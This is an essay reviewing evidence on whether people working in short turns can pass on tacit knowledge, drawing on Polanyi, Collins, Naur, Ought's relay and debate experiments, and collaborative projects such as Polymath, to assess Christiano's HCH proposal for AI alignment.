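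Polanyi mentions that the British police had a file of 550 slides of eyes, lips, chins and other features, from which witnesses could assemble a likeness. Even a good likeness was only one clue among others. When investigators showed the atomic spy Klaus Fuchs pictures of a suspected accomplice, he hesitated. He recognised the man only when he saw a film of him walking.

A teacher can pass on such a skill, but Polanyi thought the pupil then discovers something the teacher could not put into words. Medical students learn the symptoms of diseases from books but have to learn to recognise them at the bedside. A taxonomist may need many years of practice to become expert at classifying new insects.

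However, other people can sometimes find out what a skilled person can't tell them. Polanyi describes an experiment in which the psychologists Lazarus and McCleary showed people nonsense syllables and gave them an electric shock after certain ones. The participants came to expect a shock when they saw those syllables, but named the wrong ones when asked. Anyone who recorded their reactions could have worked out which syllables led to a shock. Polanyi accepted that studies of movement can identify some of the acts that make up a skill, but he thought such studies were always incomplete, because nobody acquires a skill just by learning its fragments.

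Christiano conceded that amplification can recover a trained skill only by relearning it from scratch, and that if the skill depends on facts about the world, people have to gather those facts from the world again. He didn't mind losing the skill, because he wanted the team to work out a good way of turning data into behaviour and then apply it to whatever data it has. On this view, the important question is whether a team with no training in radiology could learn to diagnose from a large collection of scans and outcomes.

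They might, without any of them becoming a radiologist in a week. Some could test whether tumours tend to have ragged edges, and others whether tumours are denser than the tissue around them. Or they could train a neural network on the scans. Programs trained this way now recognise faces well, although engineers can't read the rules out of the network. A team that did this would recover the skill but not an understanding of it, which is what Zhu feared.

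### Ramanujan's methods

The Indian mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan left nearly 3,900 results, mostly identities and equations, and credited his family goddess with his insights. Mathematicians have proved nearly all of these results correct, but the post *Can HCH epistemically dominate Ramanujan?* expresses doubt that anyone since has reasoned as he did. It uses his case to question whether people who spell out their reasoning in words could reproduce such intuition.

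Christiano defined the term in *Towards formalizing universality*. Suppose an observer can consult both a team and a theorem-proving program. The team epistemically dominates the program if the observer, whatever they learn about the beliefs of both, always goes by the team's. If the program gives a conjecture a 90 per cent chance of being true and the team gives it 40 per cent, the observer also settles on 40. In symbols,

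E[X | Φ(E₁, E₂)] = E[E₁[X] | Φ(E₁, E₂)]

Here X is any bounded quantity, E₁ is the team's expectation, E₂ is the program's, E is the observer's, and Φ is what the observer has learned about E₁ and E₂.

Programs don't usually state beliefs, so Christiano allows any reasonable way of attributing beliefs to them. For example, if a program outputs 1 for a certain number and would have output 0 if that number were not prime, one can say the program knows the number is prime. The team has to do at least as well as every belief that someone could reasonably attribute to a program. The team can't dismiss a method just because they don't understand it, since an observer who has seen the method succeed a thousand times will trust its next answer more than the team's doubts.

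In one story about Ramanujan, he hears a puzzle about a street with houses numbered from 1 to n. The house numbers to the left of one house, x, add up to the same total as those to its right, and n is between 50 and 500. Ramanujan replied with a continued fraction that solves the puzzle for every possible street. He explained that he knew at once that the answer was a continued fraction, asked himself which one, and then the answer came to him.

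A commenter thought this less mysterious than it sounds. The condition on the house numbers is x² = n(n + 1)/2, and a little algebra turns it into

(2n + 1)² − 2(2x)² = 1

This is a case of Pell's equation, which mathematicians routinely solve with continued fractions. The relevant fraction is 1 + 1/(2 + 1/(2 + …)), which equals the square root of 2. Cutting it off after successive terms gives 3/2, 7/5, 17/12, 41/29, 99/70, 239/169 and 577/408. Every second one, starting with 3/2, solves the equation. The last gives 2n + 1 = 577 and 2x = 408, so the street has 288 houses and the house is number 204. The commenter thought that an experienced mathematician could see the connection to Pell's equation within a minute. A clerk who knows only arithmetic could find the same house by testing all 451 street lengths, but wouldn't discover the rule for other streets.

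Bruce Berndt, who proved all 3,542 theorems in the notebooks Ramanujan wrote before moving to Cambridge, was convinced that nothing simply came to Ramanujan. Ramanujan once told a visitor that 1729, the number of his taxi, is the smallest number that is a sum of two cubes in two ways (1³ + 12³ and 9³ + 10³), but according to Berndt, Ramanujan had written this down before he came to Cambridge. If Berndt is right, Ramanujan's intuition was largely a trained skill. The commenter concluded that anything able to imitate winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, should be able to imitate Ramanujan too. A newcomer couldn't acquire such a skill in a week but might already have it.

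Another commenter was more worried about the amount of work required. To dominate a program that reasons like Ramanujan, HCH would probably have to work out how the program reasons and why this succeeds, and then reproduce the reasoning. Christiano assumed that a team with a budget of kN can dominate a program with a budget of N, where k is a fixed number. No fixed k would be large enough if the work of understanding a program grew with the square of its running time. A program that runs for 10 hours would then take 100 hours to understand, and one that runs for 1,000 hours would take a million. Understanding the Ramanujan-like program might also require a new theory of logical uncertainty, which concerns how confident to be in mathematical statements that nobody has proved.

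Christiano had a similar worry. In his example, a program fills a large table with numbers by solving an optimisation problem, then reads its stock market forecast from one cell. The other cells correspond to facts about the world, but they are not labelled. The team would have to work out which fact each cell corresponds to, and Christiano hoped this would not be much harder than finding the program. He called the discussion pretty speculative, and he was much more worried about opaque programs that just work than about agents that design better agents.

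In reply to the worry about the amount of work required, someone suggested a weaker goal, in which the team rejects any program it can't understand within kN steps. This would be safer, but the team would have to do without a program like Ramanujan until somebody could explain it. The team could still use the program's mathematical results, because it can check a proof without knowing how anyone thought of the theorem, but it couldn't check a stock-market forecast this way because a forecast comes with no proof.

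Whether a team dominates a program also depends on what the observer knows. Christiano noted that if the designers limit how much each worker can see, the team loses any know-how that people can use only when they see more. An observer with that know-how would then no longer trust the team on everything. Christiano suggested judging the team from the viewpoint of someone who knows less. For example, he argued that you should be fairly pleased to be convinced that you would expect good outcomes from an AI if you knew little chemistry, even though the AI might still cause a disaster that a chemist would have foreseen.

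### Apparatus that nobody built from the papers

Collins studied how laboratories copied the TEA laser, which a Canadian defence laboratory first ran in 1968 and announced in 1970. In the summer of 1971, he interviewed people at the seven British laboratories he found that had built one or were trying to. Someone who had already built the simpler version could build another in a few days. But nobody he spoke to had succeeded from written sources alone, although several had tried. The laboratories that succeeded learned through visits, telephone calls or exchanges of staff with a laboratory that had a working laser. His respondents also described two failed attempts to learn from someone who had all the details but had never built the laser.

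Often the experts didn't know which details mattered. One laboratory received equations for the shape of the electrodes, got the impression that it had to machine them very precisely, and found this impossible. Another British laboratory filed its electrodes roughly to shape from templates, an American one used lengths of aluminium banister rail, and both lasers worked. Collins estimates that sharing this knowledge could have saved about six months and £2,000. Another laser worked because of a property of its transformer that people then considered insignificant, and a visitor noticed this only because he had built lasers before.

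Secrecy explains some of these failures. A member of the Canadian laboratory told Collins that an article always contains enough to show that its authors have done something, but never enough for others to do it. The British universities saw one another as competitors, and one scientist admitted to giving true but incomplete information. Christiano's team would have no such rivalries. A later article gave scale drawings, part numbers and instructions for making a special tool, but Collins didn't yet know whether anyone could build a laser from it. An American laboratory that wanted to try first telephoned the authors.

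Collins doesn't claim that building the laser from published sources is impossible. A British and a French laboratory were no more than six months behind the Canadians in developing a more advanced version, so people can also rediscover what hasn't been written down. A large team with a workshop could have tried many electrodes and would probably have found something like the banister rail. One British group gave up after making what looked like an exact copy of a working laser and failing to explain why it didn't work, but in a relay the next scientist could at least try something else.

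Rediscovery can take a long time, however. *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2001) describes measurements of sapphire's quality factor, which measures how slowly a vibration in the crystal dies away. Western scientists first succeeded in repeating the measurements in 1999, about 20 years after Russian scientists had made them. Collins attributes at least some of the delay to missing tacit knowledge.

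People who spend time with experts can learn even what the experts don't know they know. Polanyi writes, in a passage reproduced in Veritas Journal's *Polanyi on Tradition and Authority*, that an apprentice who watches a master unconsciously picks up rules the master couldn't state. Taber (2013), reviewing a later book by Collins, reports that Collins locates an important part of tacit knowledge in society and compares individuals to parasites that feed on it. If this is right, the knowledge survives when people leave, as long as newcomers spend time among those who have it. In a relay with one worker at a time, newcomers don't get that contact. Copies of a single person can talk to each other, but they start out with only what that person had absorbed.

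### A program without its programmers

Naur argued that the main product of programming is what he called a theory, held in the programmers' heads, even though code might seem the easiest work to hand over because it is already text. Someone with the theory can explain how each part of the program relates to the activity it supports, justify why the part is as it is, and find a good way to change the program when needs change.

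In Naur's main example, group A had written a compiler, a program that translates a programming language into instructions for a computer. Group B wanted to extend it to a slightly larger language on a different computer. Group A gave group B the annotated code, much additional discussion of the design, and personal advice. In several major cases, group B still proposed additions that ignored facilities the compiler already had, although the documentation discussed them at length. These additions would have destroyed the design's power and simplicity. Members of group A saw this instantly and suggested simple solutions within the existing structure.

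Group B finished its compiler, and other programmers in its organisation later took it over without help from group A. After about ten years, a member of group A learned that the original structure was still visible but that many kinds of shapeless additions had made it useless. Each change may have produced the right output, but Naur points out that programmers can usually make a given change in many correct ways, and that only someone with the theory can tell which ones fit the design.

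His other example is a system of about 200,000 lines that monitored industrial production. The programmers who traced its faults had worked on it full time for several years. They relied almost entirely on their own knowledge and the annotated code, and could not think of any other documents that would help them. At ten lines a minute, a newcomer would need more than eight weeks just to read the code.

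Naur concluded that recovering a program's theory from its documentation alone is "strictly impossible", but a few sentences later he says that doing so is costly at best and may produce a theory different from the original. His two examples could not prove it impossible, and in neither did anyone try to recover the theory from documents alone. Christiano's claim is about results, so a new team needn't recover the original theory if it can build a different one that works as well. Naur recommends letting a new team solve the problem afresh, which he thinks would cost no more and possibly less. Programmers who work a week each could do this only for a program small enough to build in a week, or one they can divide into pieces that small.

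Naur would have doubted that people can divide a theory among themselves. He thought that a theory in a person's head has no inherent parts, whereas Christiano would give constraint A to one person and constraint B to another. One compromise, based on the compiler case, is for some people to spend their whole week studying the design and reviewing other people's changes, without making any of their own. But group B had also studied the documentation and still overlooked what was in it. *Holding A Theory*, a reply to Naur, argues that a program does transmit part of its theory, because careful readers can follow traces of it in the code. The compiler's structure was indeed still recognisable after ten years, though it was no longer useful by then.

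### What a week can recover

For a trained newcomer who has only the notes and a week, the prospects differ from one kind of knowledge to another:

| Kind of knowledge | What a written handover loses | How a team might recover it | Whether a week is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal theory in a familiar field | The speed of intuition | Apply the rules step by step, or train a network to predict the result | Usually |
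| New mathematical concepts | Ways of thinking about them that suggest the next step | Talk to people who use them, or write better explanations | Only if the concepts are close to what the newcomer knows |
| A flash of insight | How its author found the idea, though not the idea itself | Collect many suggestions and divide up the judging | Yes, if a newcomer has some chance of having the idea and others can recognise it |
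| A trained skill, such as diagnosis | Most of the skill | Learn it again from examples, or train a network on them | No, if the skill takes years to learn |
| An opaque method that works | The reasons why it works | Check each result, or reverse-engineer the method | Often for checking a result; nobody knows for reverse-engineering |
| Building delicate apparatus | Details that the experts don't know matter | Visit a working laboratory, or experiment | Yes for someone who has built one; otherwise doubtful |
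| The theory of a large program | Which changes fit the design, and why | Work alongside the original programmers, or start again | No, unless the program divides into small pieces |

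## Experiments in which people pass on unfinished problems

Several experiments have tested relays and trees with people working in turns of minutes instead of weeks. In 2017 Buck Shlegeris turned Christiano's ideas into a game he called relay programming. The first player receives a programming problem by email and has ten minutes to reply with whatever the second player should receive. Each new player does the same until somebody solves the problem.

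Shlegeris took his example from Project Euler, a website of mathematical problems that people usually solve by writing a program. The digits of 41,063,625, which is 345³, can be rearranged to form exactly two other cubes. The task is to find the smallest cube whose digits can form exactly five cubes, including itself. He was 75 per cent confident that he could solve it in five hours, but he didn't expect to get far in ten minutes. He suggested that the players keep a list of tasks at the top of the email. The first player might name three approaches, the next three could each write a summary of one, and the fifth could read the summaries and choose an approach.

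He guessed that some work, such as building the visible part of an app, would take less than twice as long this way. But he thought that no number of copies of himself, working in ten-minute turns with internet access but no translation tools, could translate a complicated English sentence into idiomatic French.

### The relay game

Ought, a non-profit laboratory that studied ways of splitting up reasoning, ran the game from September to November 2018. Ben Goldhaber led the project and built the software. Each player had ten minutes, and players shared a Google document for notes and an editor for code. The website could check a final answer automatically. Goldhaber and Evans (2020) described the game in *Solving Math Problems by Relay*.

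The 103 programmers who volunteered began 40 problems and solved four, in a total of 48 hours of work. Twenty-five of the problems had chains of more than five people. An earlier count, in a progress report by Ought (2018), was 98 users, about 47 hours and four solutions.

The published table covers ten of the 40 problems and compares the relay's time with an estimate of how long one player would need:

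| Problems | Relay time | Estimated solo time | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four solved | 240 minutes | 141 minutes | 1.7 |
| Six unsolved | 1,230 minutes | 255 minutes | More than 4.8 |

A labour ratio of 1.7 would mean only a small amount of extra labour, but it is based only on the solved problems. The unsolved problems received almost five times the labour that one person should have needed, and it is unknown how much more they would have taken. They were not much harder by the estimates, which put the average time for one player at about 43 minutes per problem, compared with 35 minutes for the solved problems.

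The solo times are only estimates, since Ought didn't have people solve the same problems alone under controlled conditions. The other 30 problems received an average of about 47 minutes of work each, a little more than the 40 minutes a single player would have needed for an average problem in the table, so many of those chains ended before anyone could tell whether the relay was working. Goldhaber and Evans concluded only that a relay of inexperienced players is probably less efficient than one person at problems of this kind.

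### Bugs, long notes and clear next steps

The longest chain had 41 players, who spent nearly seven hours on a problem called Pandigital Step Numbers. In a step number, each digit differs from the next by one, as in 45656. A pandigital number contains every digit from 0 to 9. The task is to count the numbers below 10⁴⁰ that are both. The players' program kept a record of which digits had appeared, but one line failed to mark the first digit as present. A program with this bug would leave out 9876543210, because its only 9 is the first digit.

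The bug was still there when the last player finished, and it probably contributed to the failure. To find it, a player had to understand both the problem and a fairly large program within ten minutes. A player who trusted the existing code and worked on another part would have left the bug in place. Ought's progress report noted that players found it hard to be confident in strangers' code, and that some did introduce bugs.

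One player later described joining a chain and finding ten pages of notes that listed everything people had tried but gave no clear next step. In a few cases, he spent his full ten minutes reading the problem and the notes, and had no time even to restate them for his successor. He made the most progress when the notes named a specific task. On a problem about prime numbers, for example, the task was to write a fast test for whether a number is prime, which he could do in ten minutes without understanding the rest of the problem.

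This is the arrangement Christiano hoped for, in which a worker needs only a small part of the state. But somebody had to understand the problem well enough to see that it needed a primality test. The player added that steps like this were not always available, because finding a bug often requires understanding the problem as well as the program.

Players also labelled their notes with square brackets and crossed out abandoned ideas so that newcomers could see what to skip. On another problem, Prime Triples Geometric Sequence, some players spent their turns tidying a messy document and writing out next steps. Ought's report also recommended writing tests for each part of the program. In the 41-player chain, a test on a short number with a known answer might have exposed the bug.

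Players usually needed several turns to learn to work this way. At first they tried to make as much progress as they could, when the team would have gained more if they had contributed a little and left the next player a better starting point. They also varied widely in skill. Some could not have solved the problems alone even with unlimited time, so a relay of such players could fail for reasons unrelated to passing the work on.

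Some problems were easier to take over than others. In Prize Strings, a school rewards pupils who are never absent three days running and are late at most once. The task is to count how many possible 30-day attendance records earn the prize. A program can go through the days one at a time and keep six totals, one for each combination of whether the pupil has already been late and whether the record ends in zero, one or two absences. A newcomer can understand such a program quickly, and players solved the problem by building on one another's work. On A Scoop of Blancmange, players reached an answer after 13 turns that was off by only one hundred-millionth, but the website marked it wrong, so the problem counted as a failure.

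A critic of HCH heard a harsher account from another participant, who said the notes were mostly useless and people kept repeating one another's work. Eventually somebody, usually the same person, would ignore the document and solve the whole problem in a single turn. If most of the successes happened this way, the relay contributed little to them. However, the account is second-hand and doesn't fit Prize Strings.

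Goldhaber later judged that he couldn't conclude much about the larger question. The groups had found the problems hard, but he couldn't tell whether this was because of the problems, the teams or the software. He did come away thinking that notes should let each player hide what the next one doesn't need, and that anyone who hands out part of a problem should first decide what form the answer will take.

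### Trees of reading questions

Ought tested trees of questions as well as relays. Its program Mosaic showed each participant one question, which they could answer or split into smaller questions for others. In late 2018, groups of seven to ten people from OpenAI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and similar organisations held seven one-hour sessions. In six of them, they worked on reading comprehension questions from the SAT, an American university entrance test, usually with 90 seconds for each piece of work.

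Questions that take one person five to ten minutes took the groups at least one to two hours, about twelve times as long, and the groups finished only a few in the time they had. Ought thought that the time limit had made people frantic, and became more optimistic about limiting how much each person could read and write, for example to 400 characters. It also began to use "oracles", people with the full text and unlimited time who answered the easier subquestions directly. This saved labour, but people working for short periods no longer did the whole job.

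The report called splitting up reasoning "neither surprisingly easy nor surprisingly hard". Its author was confident that with more practice and time, the participants could learn to answer the SAT questions reliably. But he or she suspected that the sessions hadn't yet reached the hardest part of the problem.

In March 2019 Ought switched from splitting up tasks to splitting up the evaluation of answers. Ought's *What we do and why* (2019) gives several reasons. Checking an answer is often easier than producing it, as with a completed Sudoku, and doesn't require rebuilding abilities that experts already have. Ought had also found that splitting up any interesting task required extremely large trees of subtasks.

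In the new experiments, a judge had to decide what a critic thought of a music album without reading the review. Two experts who had read it proposed different answers, one honestly and the other trying to mislead the judge. Neither could lie about quotations. The judge could read at most 650 characters and ask up to six questions. For each question, the experts again gave two answers, and a new judge had to choose between them in the same way. Eventually, a judge had to choose without asking any further questions.

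These trees grew large too. In an extreme case, 22 people worked on 195 assignments for more than two months and never reached a decision at the top of the tree. Ought then had the experts agree on one branch to explore and concede the rest, which kept the trees small enough to finish. It had expected people to develop good strategies as they played, but most of the good strategies they found were too closely fitted to the rules of the game. In October 2019, Ought reported that it had not yet shown that the method worked reliably.

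### Arguments about film reviews

In its next experiment, Ought used much smaller trees and measured the results. An expert read a film review and made a claim about the film that was almost certainly true or almost certainly false, for example that it takes a progressive stance on gender relations. The expert then built an argument for the claim from subclaims and quotations, and a second expert added quotations against it. Other people each judged one step without seeing the rest of the argument or the review.

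Ought (2020) analysed 49 of these arguments, 24 for true claims and 25 for false ones, using 2,722 judgments. People who saw only the claim did no better than chance. With two-level arguments and the most favourable settings, the method accepted only one of the 25 false claims, but it also rejected 14 of the 24 true ones. It classified 69 per cent of the claims correctly, compared with 65 per cent for one-level arguments. This difference is too small to show that the second level helped.

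The favourable settings matter because judges disagreed widely about the same step. The method ranked their estimates of the chance that a step was valid and took the value at a chosen point in the ranking. For example, if four judges gave 10, 20, 30 and 40 per cent, the value a quarter of the way up was 17.5 per cent. A claim failed if any step's value fell below a chosen threshold. Ought picked the best settings after seeing the data. With the value a quarter of the way up and a threshold of 50 per cent, accuracy fell to 59 per cent, and four in ten accepted claims were false.

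Some of the errors are small examples of wide state. One false claim was that a film featured high-school activists, supported by quotations in which the reviewer called the people in the film "rich kids" and "slumming brats". The reviewer meant immature adults. The evidence for this, such as a mention that one of them had finished college, was scattered across a review of perhaps 5,000 characters, but a rebuttal could contain only 200. In another review, a whole paragraph made it clear that the reviewer liked the film, but no single sentence conveyed much about its quality. Someone who read the full reviews would have understood both points in a couple of minutes.

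A larger tree might handle such cases, and Ought expected it to. But Ought's employees had written the claims and arguments, and had chosen claims that suited two-level trees. Independently chosen claims could have been harder. The judges were also evaluating arguments written by someone who had the whole text, so even perfect scores wouldn't have shown that people with 400 characters each could construct those arguments.

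### Why Ought stopped

Ought ended these experiments at the end of 2019 and began to build Elicit, first a tool for forecasters and later an AI research assistant. In a 2024 Latent Space interview, *Supervise the Process of AI Research*, Elicit's founders Andreas Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun explained the change mainly by timing and motivation. People in the early experiments had stood in for AI systems that didn't exist yet. Once language models could do some of the work, the founders said, a product could affect how people reason more directly than publishing research and waiting for others to apply it. Stuhlmüller said Ought could have run the same experiments with the models if they had existed in 2017.

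Ought didn't claim that the experiments had succeeded, or that failure had forced it to stop. A reader of Evans's announcement of the film-review results later asked what had happened and what it implied for alignment plans that depend on splitting up reasoning. The results support no firm answer. One commenter pointed out that Ought had tried things that would strengthen the case for safety if they worked, and hadn't looked for tasks whose failure would rule the idea out. The experiments are still mild evidence against the optimists, because a page of text should have been an easy first step and participants didn't reliably succeed at it.

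### Chains that improve a wheel

Psychologists who study cultural evolution run a different kind of relay, called a transmission chain, in which each participant inherits a product and tries to improve it. In *Causal understanding is not necessary for the improvement of culturally evolving technology* (2019), Maxime Derex and colleagues asked chains of five people to increase the speed of a wheel that rolled down a sloping track. The wheel had four spokes, each with a weight that participants could slide in or out. Each participant had five attempts, then passed on their last two arrangements and the speed each had produced.

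A wheel's speed depends on where its weight is. A wheel with its weight near the hub is easier to set spinning. If all its weight were at the hub, it would accelerate twice as fast as a wheel with all its weight at the rim. Off-centre weight can also give a wheel a push at the start, if the heavy side is in the right place. The researchers tested whether participants understood this by asking them to predict which of two wheels would be faster.

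The wheels became faster from one participant to the next, but the predictions didn't become more accurate. In a second version of the experiment, participants also wrote down a theory for their successors, but the wheels didn't improve any more quickly. Most theories mentioned only one of the two effects, and people who inherited such a theory explored fewer possibilities.

This finding supports Christiano's claim about results, since a chain of people can produce something better than any of them could explain. It also gives some experimental support to Zhu's worry about human transistors, although these participants were free to think about what they were doing. And it complicates the advice to pass on reasons along with results, because a wrong or partial explanation can be worse than none, at least when the successor has only five attempts and could have learned more by trying something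 new.

However, the wheel was easy to pass on because its state was just four positions and a speed, and each attempt immediately showed whether a change had helped. The 41 players with the faulty program had no such feedback. Project Euler shows whether an answer is right but not whether it is close, so none of them could tell that the program was one line from being correct.

Without a reliable score, a chain can also preserve a mistake. In *Exploring Iterative and Parallel Human Computation Processes* (2010), Greg Little and colleagues paid online workers to describe images, think of company names and decipher blurred text. Some workers built on earlier answers and others started from nothing. Building on earlier answers raised the average quality, significantly so for the descriptions and names. But the workers who started from nothing produced more varied answers, which is useful when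 a team needs only one good idea. With the blurred text, a poor early guess could mislead later workers. Occasionally asking someone in a relay to ignore the notes would help protect against this, at some loss of efficiency.

### From ten minutes to a week

A working week is as long as 240 ten-minute turns. Someone with a week could read ten pages of notes, rerun the program, write tests and still have most of the time left. Shlegeris expected two-week turns to be quite a bit easier than ten-minute ones, and much of what went wrong in his game seems to have come from having too little time per turn.

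How far these results apply to week-long turns depends on why the players lost time. The four solved problems took 24 ten-minute turns, but one player would have needed an estimated 141 minutes, so each turn produced just under six minutes of progress. If the other four minutes were a fixed time needed to get started, they would take up less than 0.2 per cent of a week, and a relay of scientists working a week each would lose almost nothing.

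If the loss instead came from reading earlier work, it would have grown as the work accumulated. In the catch-up model, six turns of ten minutes produce 35 minutes of progress if a newcomer needs about 0.22 minutes to absorb each minute of earlier work. At that rate, the relay would stall at about 45 minutes of progress. Scientists with 40 hours each would stall at about 182 hours, or four and a half weeks, so no number of them could match one scientist working a year. The actual loss was probably a mixture of both kinds, since some players spent their whole turn on the notes and others found a task that needed hardly any reading.

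The game was easier than the relay in Christiano's question in one respect, because its problems would have taken one player only 20 to 90 minutes, or two to nine turns. A year of science would take 50 one-week turns, so the scientists would have to keep their notes usable and their mistakes under control through many more stages. The game was also unfair to the relay, because a person working alone for 35 minutes never has to put the problem down, while a scientist working for a year has to go back to her own notes too. The player who described the ten pages of notes said the game felt much like returning to a problem of his own after a break without good notes.

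## How real research and engineering projects survive a change of people

Laboratories and companies often lose people, and many of their projects continue. These handovers are more realistic than ten-minute turns at a puzzle, but people usually stay for months or years and overlap with colleagues who know the work. Real projects can therefore show what makes a handover succeed or fail, but not whether a week is long enough.

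### Narrower experts and larger teams

If each generation has to learn more before it can add anything, as in the story of the alchemists, inventors' careers should have changed over time. In *The Burden of Knowledge and the 'Death of the Renaissance Man'* (2008), the economist Benjamin Jones looked for such changes in 2.1 million US patents from 1975 to 1999, using a public website to find birth dates for about 56,000 inventors.

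| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Inventors per patent | From 1.73 to 2.33 over the whole period |
| Age at first patent | Up 0.66 years per decade |
| Chance that a lone inventor changes field between patents | Down about 6 per cent per decade |

Team size rose in all 36 technical categories Jones examined. The age figure is less certain because he could match only a quarter of the inventors he looked up, and these were not a random sample.

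Jones also compared fields. To estimate how much knowledge lies behind a patent, he counted the patents it cites, the patents those cite, and so on. Inventors in fields with more knowledge behind them worked in larger teams and changed field less often. Drug patents had 2.91 inventors on average, and patents for amusement devices had 1.41. But inventors in fields with more knowledge behind them did not start patenting noticeably later. In 31 of the 36 categories, the average age at first patent was about 29. Jones counted only people who first patented between 25 and 35, so the averages could not differ much, though he reports the same pattern for other age ranges.

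Inventors in a deep field mostly seem to learn a smaller part of it and rely on colleagues for the rest. Christiano's reply about sharing out knowledge requires this. Jones gives the microprocessor as an example. Ted Hoff had the idea and developed it with Stan Mazor, but neither really knew how to turn their design into a working chip. Federico Faggin did, and according to the history Jones quotes, he was probably the only person in the world who could. A team can divide knowledge this way as long as somebody realises what is missing and finds the person who has it.

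New people still need time to learn. *Age and Great Invention* (Jones, 2010) finds that innovators are productive over a shrinking part of their lives. The age at which they start rises slowly, by 0.66 years per decade, or about one year every 15 years. This trend concerns education, not learning the state of a particular project.

Larger teams seem to do different work as well. Wu, Wang and Evans, in *Large teams develop and small teams disrupt science and technology* (2019), analysed more than 65 million papers, patents and software products from 1954 to 2014. Smaller teams tended to introduce new ideas, and larger ones to develop existing ideas. The measure, which a summary on AcaWiki describes, depends on what later authors cite. Let a be the number of later works that cite the new work but none of its references, b the number that cite both, and c the number that cite only the references.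 Then

D = (a − b)/(a + b + c)

If 50 later papers cite a new paper but not its references, 20 cite both, and 30 cite only the references, D is 0.3. A work that makes its predecessors irrelevant has a D close to 1.

A work without references also gets a D of 1 as soon as anybody cites it, so a short reference list can make a work look original. This probably doesn't explain the result for patents, because Jones found that larger teams of inventors tended to cite fewer earlier patents, but it could matter more for papers. Unusual ideas may also lead to small teams, rather than the reverse, if people who have such ideas struggle to attract collaborators.

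John Walsh, who studies innovation, suggests in The Conversation's *Want disruptive research?* that small teams take more risks because they have less money and fewer careers at stake. He adds that the pattern appears as teams grow from one person to ten, so it isn't limited to huge organisations. James Evans, one of the three researchers, recommends in the University of Chicago's *Bigger teams aren't always better in science and tech* that funders support many small and largely disconnected efforts. Christiano could organise 100,000 scientists this way. The study is therefore a reason not to run them as one big team, but it isn't evidence about how long each has to stay.

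### Adding people to a late project

Fred Brooks, who managed the development of IBM's OS/360 operating system in the 1960s, wrote in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975) that adding people to a late software project makes it later. Programmers now call this Brooks's law.

One reason is the time people spend talking to each other. In a team of n people, each can talk to n − 1 others. Multiplying n by n − 1 counts every pair twice, so the number of pairs is

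n(n − 1)/2

Five people form 10 pairs, and 100,000 people form about five billion. If every pair needs to talk for one minute a week, each member of a 2,401-person team spends an entire 40-hour work week talking.

But not every pair in a team has to talk. A relay of 100,000 scientists has 99,999 handovers, and a tree of 111,111 people has 111,110 links between someone who asks a question and someone who answers it. The number of pairs is a problem for Christiano only if the work's state is so wide that almost everybody needs to hear from almost everybody else.

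Brooks's other reason is that newcomers have to learn the project, and their colleagues have to take time from their own work to teach them. Suppose five programmers have ten weeks of work left, or 50 working weeks. Their manager adds five newcomers, who each need eight weeks to learn the project and take up half of one colleague's time while they do. After eight weeks, the original five have done only 20 working weeks. All ten people then finish the other 30 in three weeks, so the project takes eleven weeks instead of ten. If the newcomers could learn the project in four weeks, the work would be finished in eight.

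If five new people arrived every Monday and left for good on Friday, none would contribute anything, because learning the project takes eight weeks. The original programmers would work at half speed and finish after 20 weeks. Week-long workers would slow such a project down, but they would be useful on one that a newcomer can learn in a morning.

When all the original programmers leave, nobody remains to teach the newcomers. The project can seem to survive for years before the damage is obvious, as Naur's compiler did.

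### A proof written in blog comments

In January 2009 the mathematician Timothy Gowers asked on his blog whether many people could solve a hard problem together by posting comments. He wanted a problem that does not naturally split into a vast number of subtasks, so his experiment, the Polymath project, is a good test of Christiano's position.

Gowers chose the density Hales–Jewett theorem, which concerns a kind of noughts and crosses in which a single player tries not to complete a line. If the board has enough dimensions, a player who fills even one cell in a hundred cannot avoid completing one. Mathematicians had proved this by 1991 with advanced tools from another field, and Gowers wanted a more elementary proof. Within six weeks he announced that the group had one, according to Scientific American's *Problem Solved, LOL*.

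Michael Nielsen's *Update on the polymath project* counted nearly 300 substantive mathematical comments from about 14 people in the project's first week. Nielsen later reported that the project's timeline listed notable contributions from 23 people after seven weeks. But six professional mathematicians did most of the work. In *The polymath project*, Cranshaw and Kittur (2011) also found that a small share of participants wrote most of the content, although nearly all participants added something influential. They concluded that leadership was important to the project's success.

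The comments support Christiano's description of research. Nielsen saw excellent mathematicians follow up every small lead, abandon many ideas, and slowly combine small insights, with few great leaps. Gowers told Scientific American that a mathematician working alone may spend weeks or months on an approach that a colleague would immediately recognize as hopeless. When this happens often, a group may need less total labour than one person, for a labour ratio below one.

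However, the whole project lasted only about six weeks, and its most active members could follow it from beginning to end without handing the problem over to strangers. Polymath therefore shows that several people can share a problem that is hard to split, but not that they can keep replacing one another.

Joining late was known to be difficult. Nielsen hoped the project would find ways for outsiders to contribute without reading the entire discussion, and compared it with Kasparov versus the World, a chess game that the world champion played against a large online team. New members of that team could catch up quickly, partly because only the current position matters in chess. They could also follow the team's thinking through a public tree of analysis, which the chess player Irina Krush maintained for much of the game. Maintaining the tree required somebody who kept up with the game.

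Polymath's own record was much less convenient, because the argument was scattered across hundreds of comments and the group did not post a conventional paper until October.

### Twenty-two million small questions

The Equational Theories Project, which Terence Tao launched in September 2024, had a problem that was much easier to divide. It studied operations that combine two things into one, as addition does with numbers. Such an operation, written ◇, may obey laws such as x ◇ y = y ◇ x or x ◇ (y ◇ z) = (x ◇ y) ◇ z. The goal was to determine, for each ordered pair of laws from a list of 4,694 short ones, whether every operation that obeys the first must also obey the second. This makes 4,694 × 4,693 = 22,028,942 questions.

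One example can settle a question. Averaging two numbers obeys the first law above, because the order doesn't matter. But it breaks the second law, because averaging 0 with the average of 0 and 4 gives 1, while averaging 0 and 0 first and then averaging the result with 4 gives 2. Anyone who knows arithmetic can check this without knowing anything else about the project.

*The Equational Theories Project* (Bolan, Breitner and colleagues, 2025) reports that by 14 April 2025 more than fifty contributors had settled whether each implication was true or false. Computers did most of the routine work. Just 524 small multiplication tables refuted more than 96 per cent of the false implications. Most of the true ones followed from others, so only 10,657 needed a direct proof.

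The contributors wrote their proofs in Lean, a language that lets a program check every step. Polymath had relied on people to read and combine the contributions, which would have been impossible with over twenty million statements. In the new project, a contributor claimed a task and submitted a proof. Lean and other programs checked it, and an organiser reviewed it before adding it to the collection. Many of the informal proofs contained serious errors, but nobody had to trust a stranger's proof until it had passed the checks. The players in Ought's relay had no comparable way to check one another's code.

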